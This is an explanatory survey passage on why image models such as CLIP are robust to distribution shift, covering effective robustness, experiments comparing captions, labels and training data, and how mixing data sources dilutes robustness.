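# Pretraining and training data diversity as sources of robustness to distribution shift

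## What distribution-shift robustness is and how it is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data from which a machine-learning model learned its task and the data it receives afterwards, in a test or in use. Models often lose accuracy under such a shift, and a model that loses little is robust to it. Years of work on special training methods brought little improvement on shifts that arise naturally. From 2021, models pretrained on very large collections of web images, most famously OpenAI's CLIP, lost much less accuracy than earlier models. Researchers have since debated how much of this improvement is due to the data.

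A tumor detector can become much less accurate at a new hospital. In the Camelyon17 test, a model receives a small square of lymph-node tissue from a microscope slide and must say whether its center contains breast cancer. The training set has 302,436 squares from three hospitals, and the shifted test set has 85,054 from a different hospital, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary image classifier on this task for *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten data sets with shifts from real applications. It scored 93.2% on new squares from the training hospitals and 70.3% on squares from the new one. Half the squares contain tumor, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier therefore lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The most likely cause is that hospitals stain their slides differently.

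In the notation of Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of the field, a shift exists whenever the training distribution p_train differs from the test distribution p_test. With x for the input and y for the label, the survey lists three kinds:

- Covariate shift changes the inputs, p(x), and leaves the relation between input and label, p(y|x), as it was. Slide staining is close to a pure case, since a tumor under a paler dye is still a tumor.
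- Label shift changes how common each label is, p(y), while the inputs within each label look the same. A clinic where few samples contain tumor would produce it.
- Concept shift changes p(y|x), the right answer itself. The survey's example is the question of which team Lionel Messi plays for, to which a model with only pre-2023 data may answer Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami.

Most of the image tests discussed below are closest to covariate shift. They are also natural shifts, a term that *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses for test sets of unmodified images. Synthetic shifts alter existing images by adding noise, blur or adversarial perturbations (tiny changes computed to cause errors). Robustness to one kind of shift is a poor predictor of robustness to the other. Across the models that Taori and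 colleagues tested, robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness on a natural shift (r = 0.24), and robustness to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with it (r = −0.05).

### Ways of training a model

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts a model's parameters to minimize its average error over all training examples, regardless of which domain (which hospital, say) each example comes from. Domain generalization methods train on examples labeled by domain and change the objective so that the model should also work on domains absent from the data. One such method, CORAL, penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the model's internal features. Another, IRM, penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs from domain to domain. Koh and colleagues found that these methods rarely beat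 standard training.

Pretraining changes a network's starting point for training instead of the objective. The network first trains on a large general data set and then serves as the backbone for many tasks. Fine-tuning continues training on a task's data and may change every parameter. A linear probe changes less, since it keeps the backbone frozen and trains only a new final layer on the task's examples. A zero-shot model is the pretrained model used without any training on the task's examples, so it needs another source of information about the classes. CLIP uses language for this.

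### How CLIP learns and classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. Training proceeds in batches of N image-text pairs:

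1. The networks embed all N images and all N texts.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, for all N × N combinations.
3. For each image, the loss treats the N texts as candidate answers, of which exactly one is correct. It does the same for each text with the N images as candidates, and averages the two errors.
4. An update to both networks raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones.

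The batch size N was 32,768, so each image's correct caption competed with 32,767 wrong ones. Radford and colleagues point out that each batch is effectively a small, randomly created classification task with 32,768 classes and one example per class. "CLIP" can now refer to either the model or the technique used to train it.

Classification reuses the same matching. To sort photographs into dogs and cats, one writes a sentence for each class from a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and embeds the sentences. With u for the embedding of the image, t_k for the embedding of the sentence for class k, and s for a scale that the model learned in training, the probability of class k is

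p(k | image) = exp(s · cos(u, t_k)) / Σ_j exp(s · cos(u, t_j))

and the class with the highest probability wins. This is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text network, where a linear probe would have to learn them from labeled examples. The wording has some effect. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, the template above gave 1.3 points more accuracy than the bare class name, partly because captions on the web are seldom a single word, and partly because a bare name can be ambiguous (ImageNet contains both kinds of crane). Averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5 points. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labeled training images, which equals the original ResNet-50, a widely used network that did train on them.

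A zero-shot model cannot have learned the quirks of a data set on which it never trained. Radford and colleagues caution that this is only a partial reason to expect robustness, because the model can still use misleading patterns that its pretraining data share with the test data.

### The test sets

Research on CLIP's robustness, including *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) and *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), relies mainly on test sets that share ImageNet's classes but differ from it in some other way. Research on fine-tuning and domain generalization uses these test sets along with data sets in which a model trains on some domains and is tested on others.

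| Test set | Contents | What differs from the familiar data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs from a close repeat of ImageNet's original collection procedure | Small differences in how crowd workers selected images |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes | The medium |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes | The medium, with color and texture gone |
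| ImageNet-A | Unmodified images of 200 classes, all of which a ResNet-50 misclassified | Selection for difficulty |
| ObjectNet | Real objects, in 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's | Backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| iWildCam | Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, 182 species | The cameras, and so the scenery, lighting and mix of animals |
| FMoW | Satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use | The year, and the share of each world region |
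| Camelyon17 | Squares of lymph-node tissue, with or without tumor | The hospital |
| DomainBed | A collection of image data sets, each with several domains, such as drawings and photographs | The domain left out of training |

Some benchmarks use scores other than overall accuracy. iWildCam uses macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms and weights rare and common species equally. FMoW uses accuracy in the region where the model does worst. With standard training, Koh and colleagues measured a drop under distribution shift from 47.0 to 31.0 on iWildCam and from 48.6% to 32.3% on FMoW.

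### Effective robustness

Comparing models only by their accuracy under shift can mislead. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the reference test set and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate under shift, but its accuracy fell by 14 points from the reference set, while the first model's fell by 5. Its lead might come entirely from being a better classifier in general. A measure of robustness should therefore show whether a model does better under shift than expected from its reference accuracy.

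Effective robustness answers that. For a model f,

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_reference(f))

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy that baseline models with reference accuracy x typically reach. The function β comes from a regression. One collects many baseline models, measures both accuracies for each, and draws the trend line through the points. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it out as

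logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b, with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

and obtain w and b by least squares. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and on that scale the relation between the two accuracies is close to a straight line. Taori and colleagues fitted their line to 78 standard models, meaning models that had trained on ImageNet alone with no technique aimed at robustness. They left out of the fit all models with such a technique or with extra data, since those were the ones to be judged. The line explained essentially all the variation among standard models on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (0.95).

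Fang and colleagues supply round figures for an example on ImageNet-V2. A typical ImageNet model with 75% reference accuracy drops about 12 points, so β(0.75) ≈ 0.63. A CLIP model drops about 6. At the same 75% reference accuracy its shifted accuracy is therefore about 69%, and

ρ ≈ 0.69 − 0.63 = 0.06,

or 6 points of effective robustness. People classify the two sets about equally well, so a perfectly robust model would have scored 75% again and earned 12 points. CLIP closes about half the gap on this test. Over seven natural shifts, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap by up to 75%.

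The size of the drop alone doesn't measure effective robustness, because the expected drop shrinks as models become more accurate. Among the models Taori and colleagues tested, the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy, 88.3%, lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, close to CLIP's loss of 6. The trend line predicted a loss of 8.6 points at that accuracy, so the model's effective robustness was 1.1 points.

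A technique can raise effective robustness, ρ, while making a model worse on both tests, if it lowers reference accuracy a great deal and shifted accuracy somewhat less. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in a given model's shifted accuracy when the technique is applied. For example, on a test of small changes between video frames, networks hardened against adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5.

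### What the measure hides

Effective robustness is a comparison with a particular group of models on a particular pair of test sets. Change either and the number changes.

The baseline models matter because β is fitted to them and is only as accurate as that fit. No single straight line fits the trend on ImageNet-A, which contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while for stronger models each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. The trend therefore bends sharply at the ResNet-50's accuracy. Several of the papers discussed here leave ImageNet-A out of some or all of their comparisons for this reason.

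Test sets that match the training data are usually called "in-distribution", but Nguyen and colleagues note that it is unclear what this should mean for a model trained on a broad sweep of the web. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet specifically, so ImageNet accuracy may understate how well it classifies the kinds of images it was trained on. If ImageNet is the reference set, that understatement would lower β and inflate ρ.

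Shi and colleagues tested whether this happens. They trained one group of models on ImageNet and another on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, and used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models looked more robust. With a reference set built from YFCC images, the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust, so each group tended to look better when the reference set did not match its training data.

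Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference accuracies at once, fitting a plane instead of a line. Averaged over four shifted test sets, the effective robustness of CLIP models trained on LAION, a large collection of captioned images from web pages, then fell from 6.0 points to 0.0, and that of the YFCC models fell from 2.6 to 0.8. The plane also fitted far better. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation among models in the LAION comparison, while the two reference accuracies together explained 98%. Larger LAION models trained by others still had 7.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8.

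This seriously weakens the claim that CLIP is robust in an absolute sense, but it weakens the claim that pretraining data help much less. The LAION model still classifies sketches better than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, and the two-reference analysis itself attributes the difference to the training data. The method requires knowledge of the training data, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's own CLIP models, whose data are private. It also assumes that the two reference sets resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted set, which would be harder to defend for a web collection that already contains many sketches.

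Koh and colleagues observe that comparing accuracy on training domains with accuracy on new ones mixes the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty. In their example, wheat plants are harder to count in regions where farmers grow them densely, so a model would do worse there even if it had trained there. Where they could, they estimated in-distribution accuracy by training on a mixture that included the new domains and testing only on those domains. The 93.2% for Camelyon17 comes from the training hospitals, so the fall to 70.3% may include some difference in difficulty.

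### The claim under examination

The argument that pretraining data is a source of robustness depends on three premises, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

The broadest claim is that robustness gains depend on the pretraining, not the later training objective. If so, swapping the backbone should change shifted accuracy far more than replacing standard training with a domain generalization method on the same backbone. Early evidence supported this claim but did not settle it. Among the 204 models that Taori and colleagues evaluated, training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. It did not do so reliably. For example, a network pretrained on 300 million of Google's images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNet-V2.

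Within pretraining, the claim is that the data matter more than the method. CLIP alone could not show this because it differed from earlier models in several ways at once. It used far more images, from different sources, with captions instead of class labels, a new loss function, and text prompts at test time. If the captions were responsible for its robustness, pretraining would still be the source of the gains, but the lesson would be to train with language, and the choice of images would matter less. To separate these explanations, Fang and colleagues ran experiments that held the images fixed and varied the method, or the reverse, and attributed the robustness gains to the diversity of the training images.

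The remaining premise is that fine-tuning mostly keeps or loses the robustness that pretraining gave, and seldom creates any. A fine-tuning method that regularly produced models with substantial effective robustness from backbones without any would count against this. Losing robustness, however, is easy. When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear probe to CLIP's features with ImageNet's training images, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over the seven shifted sets fell slightly. The probe brought a clear gain only on ImageNet-V2, the shifted set that most closely copies ImageNet's own construction.

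## Training data against training method: why CLIP was robust

Fang and colleagues tested five differences between CLIP and earlier models as possible causes of its robustness: training set size, the distribution of the images, language supervision during training, language prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss (CLIP's matching objective). They left out the design and size of the network because Radford and colleagues had already found that these did not affect CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues attributed almost all of the robustness to the training distribution and found that captions helped only indirectly, by making a varied training set easier to assemble, since nobody has to sort captioned images into classes.

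### Captions against class labels

Testing language supervision requires images with both a caption and a class label. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its images came from Flickr, where the original text was still available. Fang and colleagues started from the 14.2 million image addresses in an older, larger release of ImageNet and kept the Flickr images in the standard 1,000 classes. They also removed images missing from the standard training set and text with profanity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, each with its title, description and user tags. For 94% of the images, this text contains the class name.

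They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network on the captions, and the same image network with an ordinary classification layer on the labels. Both models used the same images, but they differed in loss, optimizer and number of training passes as well as supervision, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of supervision.

Training on labels for all the images produced a far more accurate classifier, so the models trained on labels for only some of the images are the useful ones for a comparison at similar reference accuracy. All figures are percentages.

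| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The caption model falls between its two neighbors on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, below both on sketches and above both on ObjectNet, so it has no consistent advantage. None of these models came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

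Half a million captions may be too few to teach a text network much, so Fang and colleagues repeated the training with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. Reference accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.6%, or to 38.3% with the text network frozen, but effective robustness did not improve. Replacing the captions with the template "A photo of a {label}." raised reference accuracy to 50.5%, slightly above that of the classifier trained on labels, but again did not improve effective robustness.

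### Removing most of the language from YFCC

Training CLIP on ImageNet images does not produce a robust model, so experiments on ImageNet-Captions can't show what makes other CLIP models robust. Fang and colleagues therefore used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions, on which CLIP training does give effective robustness. They asked how much of that robustness would remain if training used hardly any language.

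Their alternative to CLIP has two stages:

1. A network trains on the YFCC images alone, using SimCLR. This is a contrastive method in which the matching pairs are two altered copies of the same image (cropped or recolored, for example) instead of an image and its caption.
2. A simple text search looks for the names of ImageNet classes, or their synonyms, in each caption. An image whose caption names exactly one class receives that class as its label, and the rest drop out. This leaves 1.7 million images, 11% of the total, on which the network trains as an ordinary classifier.

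The labels were noisy, and the classes varied widely in size, with a single image in one and 280,351 in another. Training for more than one pass over the data made the classifier worse.

CLIP training on the full set, captions included, reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. The alternative, pretraining on unlabeled images and then training on 1.7 million labeled ones, reached 35.7% and 18.8%. Each model kept about 53% of its ImageNet accuracy under shift. The pretraining was essential, since a network trained from scratch on the same labeled images reached at most 5.7% on ImageNet.

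This is good evidence that a robust classifier does not need a language model or the detail in captions. It is weaker evidence that language is irrelevant, because the labels in the second stage still came from captions, and YFCC-15M contains only images that someone had described in English.

### Prompts, loss function and data set size

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of prompts by keeping one trained CLIP model fixed and changing only the text from which it builds its classifier. They tried the original templates, no template, and random words around the class name. They also varied the source of the class names, the number of templates (from 1 to 80), and the number of synonyms per class (up to four). Accuracy varied widely across more than a hundred combinations. Some poor prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same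 effect.

Effective robustness can rise while a model gets worse on both the reference and shifted test sets. Suppose a standard model scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNet-V2, and then guesses at random on half of all images. Its scores fall to about 37.5% and 31.5%. A trend line through the ImageNet-V2 figures given earlier predicts about 28% on ImageNet-V2 for a model that scores 37.5% on ImageNet, so guessing gives the model about 3 points of effective robustness.

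To test the contrastive loss, Fang and colleagues kept the training images the same (ImageNet) and varied the pretraining method. Models pretrained with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which differ considerably in how they form and compare pairs, all had little or no effective robustness. Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image and use no contrastive loss, were more robust than these models after pretraining on the same images, though much less robust than CLIP. Fang and colleagues' main conclusion doesn't explain this small effect of the pretraining method, and they left its cause open.

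They ruled out training set size as the cause because Taori and colleagues, and later *Accuracy on the Line*, had trained models on random subsets of a data set and found that a smaller subset lowers accuracy on the original and shifted test sets along the same trend line. A larger training set would therefore raise CLIP's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

### Where the inference is weak

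The argument about size has the largest gap. Random subsets show what happens when a data set shrinks, and the largest set in the caption and label experiments had 15 million images, less than 4% of CLIP's 400 million. Unlike ImageNet, a web collection also has a very long tail of rare subjects and styles. A sample of 15 million may contain a handful of images of a rare kind where 400 million contain hundreds, and a network might learn that kind only from the larger sample. Size and distribution would then be hard to separate, since a larger sample would in effect be more varied.

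Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to the training distribution by eliminating the alternatives, and they varied that distribution by replacing one whole data set with another. ImageNet's photographs were chosen to show one of 1,000 classes, while YFCC contains whatever people uploaded with an English description. The two differ in subject matter, framing, class balance, the reliability of any labels, and the number of images that resemble the shifted test sets. Any of these differences could be responsible. Diversity is a reasonable guess, but the experiments did not measure it or vary it separately.

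Testing one factor at a time can also miss effects that appear only when factors are combined. Captions added nothing on ImageNet's images, where a class name already covers most of what matters, but they might help on images that no short list of classes describes well. The YFCC experiment is evidence against this at 15 million images. However, in transfer learning, where a pretrained model goes on to learn a new task, a 2022 study by Santurkar and colleagues found caption training more robust than SimCLR when the data set was large enough and the captions were descriptive and consistent.

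### Robustness on a limited data budget

If the training distribution determines robustness, a small but well-chosen data set should produce a robust model without captions. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a new collection called JANuS. It covers 100 ImageNet classes, with images from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC, and every image has both a caption and a label. Some labels come from human annotators and others from text matching.

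One study trained ResNet-50 classifiers on images' labels and CLIP models with the same image network on their captions. Captions gave no robustness advantage at any data size, and the label-trained models were ahead from about half a million images upward. A classifier trained on 2.4 million labeled images was about as accurate under shift as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million images.

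The comparison favors the small model. It only has to recognize 100 classes, and all its training images were selected for those classes, whereas CLIP learned to match images to any text. The choice of data also depended on language, because the LAION images were filtered with CLIP. The result therefore shows that a model can become robust on a short, known list of classes with relatively little data, but not that 2.4 million images can replace 400 million in general.

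Feuer and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained on the same number of images from different sources. They measured accuracy on the 100 classes and mean accuracy over four shifted sets, without adjusting for reference accuracy. The network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images scored 95.6% on the familiar test and 50.5% under shift. The one trained on 1.2 million JANuS images scored lower on the familiar test, at 90.8%, but much higher under shift, at 65.5%. Pretraining on a broader version of ImageNet, for about ten times as many images in total, brought the shifted score only to 53.8%. The source of the images therefore mattered far more than their number, although JANuS also had many more images per tested class.

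Other results in the same study contradict the idea that data alone matters. A small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 82.3% and 46.4% on the same 1.2 million JANuS images, against the ResNet-50's 90.8% and 65.5%. Among models trained only on ImageNet, the more recent VOLO reached 55% on sketches, while the older VGG-16 reached 25%. Part of both gaps reflects general accuracy rather than robustness, since mean shifted accuracy doesn't separate the two. But Feuer and colleagues also found that the linear trend between reference and shifted accuracy fails for some newer designs, even among models with the same training data. If so, a model's position above the line doesn't depend only on its data.

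They also surveyed more than 650 published models. Below 400 million training images they found no reliable advantage for caption training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes or on a set of 100 dog breeds, though caption-trained models were ahead on the 100 JANuS classes. Above 400 million, captions might have helped, but almost nobody had trained comparable models without them.

### Image-only and image-text models at larger scale

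Image-only pretraining can now produce features about as robust as those of the best caption-trained models. This supports part of the conclusion, but the evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that the training distribution explains almost all of CLIP's robustness.

The cleanest comparison is a small one from *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a CLIP model and a DINO model on the same 10 million web images, with the same image network and number of passes. DINO learns from images alone, by relating altered views of the same image. With a linear probe on each, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNet-V2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. Captions did help to tell similar things apart, with CLIP 20.6 points better at identifying car models and 9.3 points better at bird species. The only shifted test sets were ImageNet-V2 and a similar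 re-collection of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, so the experiment does not show whether captions help with renditions or unusual viewpoints.

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) made the same kind of comparison with 2 billion web images and networks of 1 to 7 billion parameters. When attached to a language model to answer questions about images, its image-only models, called Web-DINO, outperformed the CLIP models at 5 billion parameters and above. They also matched a large published CLIP-style model on ImageNet, with linear probe accuracy of 86.5% against 86.4%. Pretraining on ImageNet alone gave worse results, which did not improve as the networks grew.

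*DINOv3* (2025), a report on an image-only model from Meta, has the widest comparison on the shifted sets, using linear probes trained on ImageNet over several frozen backbones. Perception Encoder (also from Meta), EVA-CLIP and Google's SigLIP 2 learned from captions, and the three models with DINO in their names learned from images alone.

| Backbone | Main training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
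|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 5.4 billion pairs | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion pairs | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 2 billion pairs | 87.9 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 billion images | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
| Web-DINO | 2 billion images | 85.9 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 |

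DINOv3, which was trained without captions, is within about two points of Perception Encoder on every test and well ahead of EVA-CLIP. Captions are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this level of robustness. Training on class labels can also produce it. A 22-billion-parameter network trained on Google's private collection of billions of labeled images scored 94.3% on ImageNet-R, the highest in the comparison, though under a slightly different test procedure.

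Web-DINO complicates this. Its data are the closest of any image-only model's to those of a CLIP model, and it trails Perception Encoder by 16.6 points on ImageNet-R but only 3.4 points on ImageNet. Perception Encoder's images were selected by the same procedure, but it used more than twice as many and a more refined training recipe, so the gap can't be attributed to captions alone. DINOv3 doesn't isolate the effect of web images either, because its developers chose part of its data for similarity to existing vision data sets, and one training batch in ten consisted entirely of ImageNet images. The most direct test would use the shifted sets to evaluate the CLIP models that Fan and colleagues trained on Web-DINO's images.

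Linear probes also hide one benefit of captions. An image-only model can't classify without further training, so the comparison has to fit a new layer to every model on ImageNet. A caption-trained model can skip that step. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports zero-shot scores of 85.4% on ImageNet, 96.5% on ImageNet-R and 88.2% on ObjectNet. The linear probe scores 3.9 points higher on ImageNet, but 4.3 lower on ImageNet-R and 8.0 lower on ObjectNet. Different groups ran the two sets of tests, so small differences in procedure may contribute. Still, captions seem to aid robustness by providing a classifier that has never been fitted to ImageNet, a benefit that the experiments on training supervision could not detect.

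Bolya and colleagues also supply the best evidence that the training method matters when the data do not change. They improved a standard CLIP recipe step by step while keeping the data fixed at 2.3 billion image-text pairs and the computing budget roughly constant. The changes included larger batches, a different optimizer, higher image resolution near the end of training, and stronger random cropping and recoloring. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 78.9% to 81.3% on ImageNet (2.4 points) and from 73.7% to 80.9% on ObjectNet (7.2 points). The stronger cropping and recoloring alone added 2.4 points on ObjectNet and 0.1 on ImageNet.

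*DINOv3* instead kept the method fixed and changed how the training images were selected from a pool of 17 billion. Moving from unselected images to the final mixture raised ImageNet accuracy by the same 2.4 points and ObjectNet accuracy by only 2.5. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, and selecting from one pool is a milder change than replacing ImageNet with web data. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that method affects only general accuracy.

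The recipe also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 14.5 points, but the trend there is so steep that a gain of 2.4 points on ImageNet would normally bring 19 or more. On ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of objects, accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, and the original CLIP recipe had already reached 91.1%. The case for the training distribution as the source of robustness is strongest on ImageNet-R, while on ObjectNet, with its odd angles and backgrounds, a good part of the gain came from the training method.

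## Diversity, quantity and mixture: which property of the data matters

Diversity is the usual explanation for the robustness of models trained on web data, but researchers have used that word for several properties, and a data set can have much of one and little of another:

- Variety of sources: the images come from Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and so on, instead of from one site.
- Variety of classes: the labels cover 1,000 kinds of thing instead of 100.
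- Variety within a class: "dog" includes many breeds instead of one.
- Variety of conditions: things appear by day and at night, as photographs and as drawings, or from many viewpoints.
- Variety of combinations: each class appears under many conditions, instead of each class having a condition of its own.

Experiments that vary these properties separately give different answers.

### Mixing web sources

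To test variety of sources, Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on six collections of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (images from web pages with their alternative text), RedCaps (posts on Reddit), Shutterstock (a stock-image agency) and WIT (Wikipedia). They varied the amount of data and the length of training to get models of different accuracy from each collection, then fitted a trend line to each group, where a higher line means more robustness.

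No collection was best on every test set. All six gave the same line on ImageNet-V2, but Shutterstock was best on ImageNet-Sketch, RedCaps was best on ObjectNet, and LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock led on ImageNet-R. The contents of the collections may explain these differences, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test this. Many Shutterstock captions describe vector drawings and icons, whereas RedCaps consists mostly of photographs that Reddit users posted.

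Mixing did not combine these strengths. A mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION gave a line between those of the two pure collections, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs gave much the same line as the 15-million mixture. An equal mixture of all six sources was less robust than the best single source for each shift. The same pattern appeared in ordinary classifiers trained on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and the similar CINIC-10, so it isn't limited to models trained on captions.

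Averaging the predictions of models trained on separate sources gave the same relationship between accuracy on standard and shifted test data as training one model on the mixture. A team can therefore estimate how adding a new source would affect robustness without retraining on the full mixture.

These results rule out the simplest version of the diversity claim, that adding sources makes a model more robust. A team that doesn't know which shift its model will face might still reasonably mix sources, preferring a middling result on every shift to the best result on one.

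Adding more pairs from one source barely raised the trend line either. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million pairs from LAION, and the lines for ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch hardly moved. This partly addresses the gap in Fang and colleagues' argument about size, though 100 million pairs is still only a quarter of the number OpenAI used for CLIP.

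### Why mixing dilutes robustness

Nguyen and colleagues explain dilution with a small mathematical model. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and every example has the form x = yθ + noise. Each entry of the vector θ measures how strongly one feature of the input is associated with the class. Each training or test data set has its own θ.

1. The simplest classifier averages y·x over the training examples. This recovers the training set's θ, plus an error that shrinks as the number of examples n grows.
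2. Its accuracy on a test set depends on the angle between the two vectors. With d features, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) ≈ cos(θ_test, θ) · ρ_test · (ρ/ξ) · √(n/d), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, ρ and ρ_test measure how clean the training and test data are, and ξ stands for the randomness of the training method.
3. Dividing this expression for the shifted set by the same expression for the reference set gives the slope of the trend line. The terms n, d, ρ and ξ cancel, which leaves

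   slope = cos(θ_shifted, θ) · ρ_shifted / (cos(θ_reference, θ) · ρ_reference)

More data or a better algorithm moves a model along the line, and only the direction of θ changes the line itself. Combining two training sets averages their vectors, weighted by the size of each set, so the slope for the mixture must lie between the two original slopes.

Suppose there are two features, color and outline, and both test sets are equally clean. In the reference set, only color predicts the class, so θ_reference = (1, 0). In the shifted set, outline matters more than color, with θ_shifted = (0.6, 0.8). A model trained on source A learns only color, while one trained on source B learns both.

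| Training data | θ | Slope | Shifted accuracy at 84% reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 73% |
| Source B | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 84% |
| Half A, half B | (1, 0.25) | 0.8 | 79% |

Source A is accurate but has no information about outlines, so adding it to B halves the weight the classifier gives them.

The model makes dilution look more inevitable than it is. A linear classifier for two classes has a single direction, so it must compromise between its sources, but a large network could in principle learn the useful features of both. Real networks also ended up in between in experiments, though the evidence comes from one modest image network and at most 30 million pairs.

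The same mathematics also gives a reason to select data. Suppose a model scores each example, and that model is more robust than one trained on the raw data would be. If the training set favors high-scoring examples, the slope rises toward the scoring model's slope but never exceeds it. LAION's creators similarly discarded pairs whose image and text had a CLIP similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for LAION's success, because they did not train on the unfiltered pool. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) changed only the curation of the pretraining data, keeping the network, training recipe and computing budget fixed, and the gains extended to data unlike the training set.

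### Quantity and variety before fine-tuning

Ramanujan and colleagues asked which properties of pretraining data still matter after fine-tuning. They pretrained ordinary classifiers of several designs on altered versions of ImageNet and of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They then fine-tuned every model on the 129,809 training images of iWildCam and compared its macro F1 on cameras seen in training and on new cameras. Models pretrained on all of ImageNet are much more robust on this task than models trained on iWildCam from scratch, so there was ample room for changes in the pretraining data to affect robustness.

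| What they varied | What they held fixed | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images, from 5,000 up | 1,000 classes of equal size | Robustness rises with quantity; 25,000 images help clearly, 5,000 do not help |
| Fineness of labels, from 1,000 classes to 5 | The images | Slight loss at 232 classes, clear further loss at 17; even 5 classes beat no pretraining |
| Subject: objects or animals | About 600,000 images | None |
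| Classes against images per class, by a factor of four | 60,000 or 300,000 images | None |
| Subclasses within each class, from 4 to 12 | The broad labels and number of images | None |
| Source: ImageNet, iNaturalist, generated pictures or fractals | 150,000 images | The first three are alike; fractals help much less |

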